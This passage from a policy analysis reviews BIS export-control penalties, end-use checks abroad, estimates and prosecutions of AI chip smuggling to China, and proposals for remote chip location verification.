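BIS has continued to impose large fines, including on companies that report their own violations. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to a $36.2 million penalty for selling sensors and automotive software to Huawei over four years. Bosch had reported the sales and cooperated, as GlobalFoundries had. BIS suspended about a tenth of the fine to account for a payment to the Justice Department.

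| Company and date of fine | Goods | Value of illegal transactions | Fine | Fine as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | Hard drives | $1.105 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Silicon wafers | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip design tools | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chipmaking machines | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
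| Bosch, June 2026 | Sensors and automotive software | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

Bosch paid about a quarter as much per dollar of illegal sales as Applied Materials did, so disclosure still seems to bring a substantial discount. But Bosch paid far more per dollar than GlobalFoundries, perhaps partly because its violations lasted longer and did not come from a typing mistake.

Smaller companies have paid more too. In January 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million, although it had disclosed the violations and cooperated. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) pointed out that Exyte was fined even though unaffiliated distributors had made the transfers. The goods were worth about $2.8 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Export Control Compliance*.

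In April, Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian manufacturer, received a suspended $1.7 million penalty over roughly $400,000 worth of brushes, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026). The penalty was about four times the value of the brushes but well below the legal maximum for the company's 18 violations.

Total BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, by Torres Trade Law's count. Annual totals depend heavily on when one or two big cases finish, so the fines relative to sales are better evidence that BIS has become stricter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said companies used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this changed under the Trump administration. In December 2024, Axelrod had told trade lawyers much the same about his own tenure.

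Fines may rise further under bills before Congress, while the government has cut back on training and outreach, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) also described the Commerce Department as concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. Axelrod had wanted tougher penalties and more contact between companies and his office. Coastal had no formal compliance procedures and told BIS it had not known that its sales required a licence. Threatening a company like that with a larger fine will not do much good until someone explains the rules to it.

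## Checks abroad and the smuggling of AI chips

Fines and prosecutions usually come years after the goods have left. BIS can catch diversion sooner through end-use checks, in which it visits foreign buyers to see whether an exported item is where it should be and whether they are using it as declared.

### How an end-use check works

An export control officer, a BIS enforcement official stationed abroad, usually makes the visit. The officer checks whether the company is a genuine business, whether it received the item it ordered, and whether it used the item or sent it to another country. BIS officials told the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they record one of three results. "Favourable" means BIS found no violation. "Unfavourable" means it found one, or that the company gave false information. "Unverified" means BIS could not tell, perhaps because it could not find the company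 or account for the goods. About a quarter of checks end as unfavourable or unverified. The share among all foreign buyers would probably be lower, because BIS aims its checks at suspected diversion routes.

After an unfavourable result, BIS puts the company on an internal watch list, so that staff look harder at any licence application that names it. BIS may then refuse a licence or add the company to the Entity List or the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Agents also visit the exporter to find out what it knew about the buyer. If the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, the agents explain the violation and tell it to be more careful, which would make it harder for the exporter to plead ignorance next time.

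### The 60-day policy and China

BIS depends on the host government to allow these visits, and by October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed one for over two years. On 7 October 2022, the day BIS issued the AI chip rules, Axelrod set a limit of 60 days for a government to make a check possible after BIS requests it. If the government does not, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List, and after 60 more days on the Entity List. BIS also issued a rule that day confirming that it could list a company because the company's government had delayed a check.

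The policy penalized Chinese companies when their government refused checks, which gave them a reason to press officials to allow a visit. Axelrod told Congress that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in fiscal year 2023, a record. He credited the policy, which was probably a major reason, but China had also made visits easier by lifting its strict pandemic restrictions in December 2022. The total was also high because BIS was clearing a backlog of more than two years.

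A completed check can still have an unfavourable result, and Axelrod did not say how many of the 130 were favourable. Even a favourable result shows only where the goods were on the day of the visit. In one case, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100s, worth $120 million, through a shell company in Malaysia. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips there, then shipped them to China some weeks later, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A BIS officer who visited during those weeks would also have found the chips there.

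Checks in China were also unlikely to find smuggled AI chips. Officers start from a declared sale to a known buyer, and the paperwork for a smuggled H100 lists an intermediary somewhere like Malaysia or Singapore rather than a buyer in China. An officer would need to look in the intermediary's country.

### Eleven officers in nine places

In 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers, based in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist, although smugglers often set up front companies in Southeast Asia.

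BIS sent "Sentinel" teams of two agents to countries outside the officers' regions, where they usually made 25 to 30 quick checks in a week. The teams had no budget of their own, and BIS could visit such a country only every two to three years. A front company could open, ship its goods and close between visits. Still, the officers and Sentinel teams together made over 1,500 checks in more than 60 countries in one year, the most BIS had ever done.

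The subcommittee's staff thought this was too few, and their best evidence came from Armenia and Georgia. Four American chipmakers' exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, which suggested that companies there were sending chips on to Russia. BIS made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia. Congress gave BIS extra money for such checks in a law on aid to Ukraine, but BIS could not use the money against diversion to China.

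When BIS identifies a company that diverts goods, it can add the company to the Entity List to cut off its supply. But a smuggler can set up a new shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while an investigation into the old one may take years. Listed companies could also buy through unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that rule in November 2025, during a trade truce with China, and the suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026. Even when in force, the rule does little about a new company with no listed owner on its paperwork.

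### Evidence that chips reached China

Smuggling seems to have become large-scale after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, slightly weaker versions of Nvidia's best chips, so they had less reason to smuggle. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that date. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024.

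In August 2024 the New York Times described an underground market that used smugglers and false shipping labels to get AI chips into China. The Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

Grunewald and Fist used press reports like these to estimate how many chips smugglers moved in 2024. They modelled two smuggling routes, breaking each into quantities such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sold in a year. They gave each quantity a range based on the reporting and combined the results. Their median estimate was about 140,000 chips, but the total could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the computing power for training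 AI that China acquired that year. That share could have been as low as 1% or as high as 40%, so smuggling may have been a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a higher estimate, that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. The estimate most likely comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose median for those years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000, but that figure is in H100 equivalents, a measure of computing power, and is not a count of chips. Epoch AI's median for 2024 alone, Axelrod's last full year in office, is 169,000.

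Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up the chips in criminal charges and press investigations, then adjusted for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by their likely sales, a method it took from CNAS. Epoch AI's and CNAS's estimates for 2024 are close, but this is weak confirmation because the two groups share much of their evidence and part of their method.

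Trade statistics are a more independent source. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large and involves a route that appears repeatedly in the criminal cases.

### The cases prosecutors brought later

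Prosecutors have since brought several cases over AI chips that allegedly left while Axelrod was in office or soon afterwards.

| Case | Period of conduct | Goods | Charges and convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthMade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | Over $300 million worth of servers | Owner charged and arrested, autumn 2026 |
| Florida front company | From September 2023 | 400 A100 chips | Four people charged, November 2025 |
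| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips | One man and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged by December 2025 |
| Super Micro | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion worth of servers | Three people charged, March 2026; one pleaded guilty, October 2026 |

The EarthMade case is the most troubling for Axelrod's record, because all of the alleged smuggling took place while he was in charge. Agents arrested the company's owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Lui sent GPU servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false documents about who would use them. Kovar (2026) reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling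 Scheme* that two shipping firms in Malaysia allegedly paid EarthMade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. Lui has not been convicted.

The Florida case is much smaller. Prosecutors accuse the four defendants of running a front company that received $4 million from Chinese firms to buy Nvidia chips and export them illegally, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD (2026)).

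Operation Gatekeeper led to the convictions of Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. They admitted smuggling and received more than $50 million that originated in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The case covers $160 million in exports, including attempted ones. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips as having reached China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026. Prosecutors separately charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan with conspiracy. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. BIS agents in Dallas helped investigate the network, and the authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

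The Super Micro case is by far the largest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial is due in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

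The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that went to the Southeast Asian company, and not all of it should be counted against Axelrod's tenure. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers continued to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million worth in April and May 2025, after he had left. BIS had also put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the company long before the charges became public. But the case exposes a weakness in physical checks. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another person put the serial numbers of real servers on dummies to fool inspectors.

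Other governments can conduct searches and make arrests where BIS cannot. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people in connection with $390 million worth of servers shipped to Malaysia. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

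### What Axelrod said about AI chips

Axelrod said little in public about AI chips in particular. In his May 2024 speech to the semiconductor industry, he said BIS would not let the Chinese government use America's "most sophisticated chips" for its military or for human rights abuses. He promised his team would detect and punish violations, but did not mention AI or the smuggling of advanced chips to China.

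Axelrod was far more specific about Russia. He described visiting a laboratory in Kyiv where Ukrainian experts took apart Russian missiles and drones. He also said BIS had sent American manufacturers and distributors a list of over 600 foreign parties still shipping sensitive parts to Russia, and asked them to stop supplying those parties. He mentioned no similar list for AI chips, though according to Allen, large smuggling operations were already running. When he told Congress about the checks in China, he again spoke of military programmes and human rights. Since leaving office, he has talked mostly about fines and BIS's resources.

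Officials rarely discuss open investigations, so Axelrod's office may have been working on the problem despite his silence. But he relied on publicity to make exporters more careful, and a seller of AI servers who followed his speeches would have learned much more about spotting Russian front companies than Chinese ones.

### Why so many chips got through

The most common explanation is a lack of resources. Grunewald and Fist estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling schemes in 2024 exceeded BIS's entire enforcement budget for that year. But more money would not have solved everything, because Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly prevent BIS from conducting investigations inside China.

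Another explanation is that sellers had too little reason to find out where their chips went. Nvidia usually sells to companies that build servers, which may sell through several layers of distributors and resellers. The law punishes wilful violations most severely, so a company could reduce its legal risk by not asking many questions. Nvidia once dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales", according to FDD. After the Super Micro charges, it said that compliance was "a top priority" and that it gave diverted systems no service or support, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. The lack of support makes a smuggled server less useful, but evidently not enough to deter buyers.

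The rules also left gaps. Exporters could ship AI chips to some countries without a licence, and in Operation Gatekeeper the smugglers allegedly named customers in such countries as the buyers. Without a licence application, BIS had no chance to examine the buyer before the chips left. The licence requirements that BIS announced in November 2026 for five high-risk countries should narrow this gap. Chinese companies could also generally rent AI chips in foreign data centres legally, so part of China's access to them involved no smuggling.

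The gaps in the rules probably made the shortage of officers much worse, because BIS did not know which of the many sales in Southeast Asia to check. Grunewald and Fist proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. BIS could have required this under its existing powers, and the notifications would have given the one officer covering Southeast Asia a list of places to visit.

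### Checking a chip's location remotely

An end-use check establishes a chip's location only once, while a remote check could be repeated every week. The leading method for remote checks measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia responds too slowly or stops responding, BIS would have reason to investigate.

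Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five types of location check, including video inspections. They judged only signal timing and physical inspection to be secure, accurate, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. The researchers recommended using signal timing widely and following up with a few inspections. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that such checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, though nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

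Reuters found in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method works only for shipments the authorities already suspect, whereas a check through the chip itself could cover every sale.

Critics argue that a chip's location reveals too little. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location checks alone, since they cannot detect a Chinese company renting chips abroad. The objection is weaker when the checks are used to find smuggled chips, because in the cases above the servers allegedly crossed a border.

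According to Tavenner, the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for AI chips, was still a bill in Congress at the end of October 2026.
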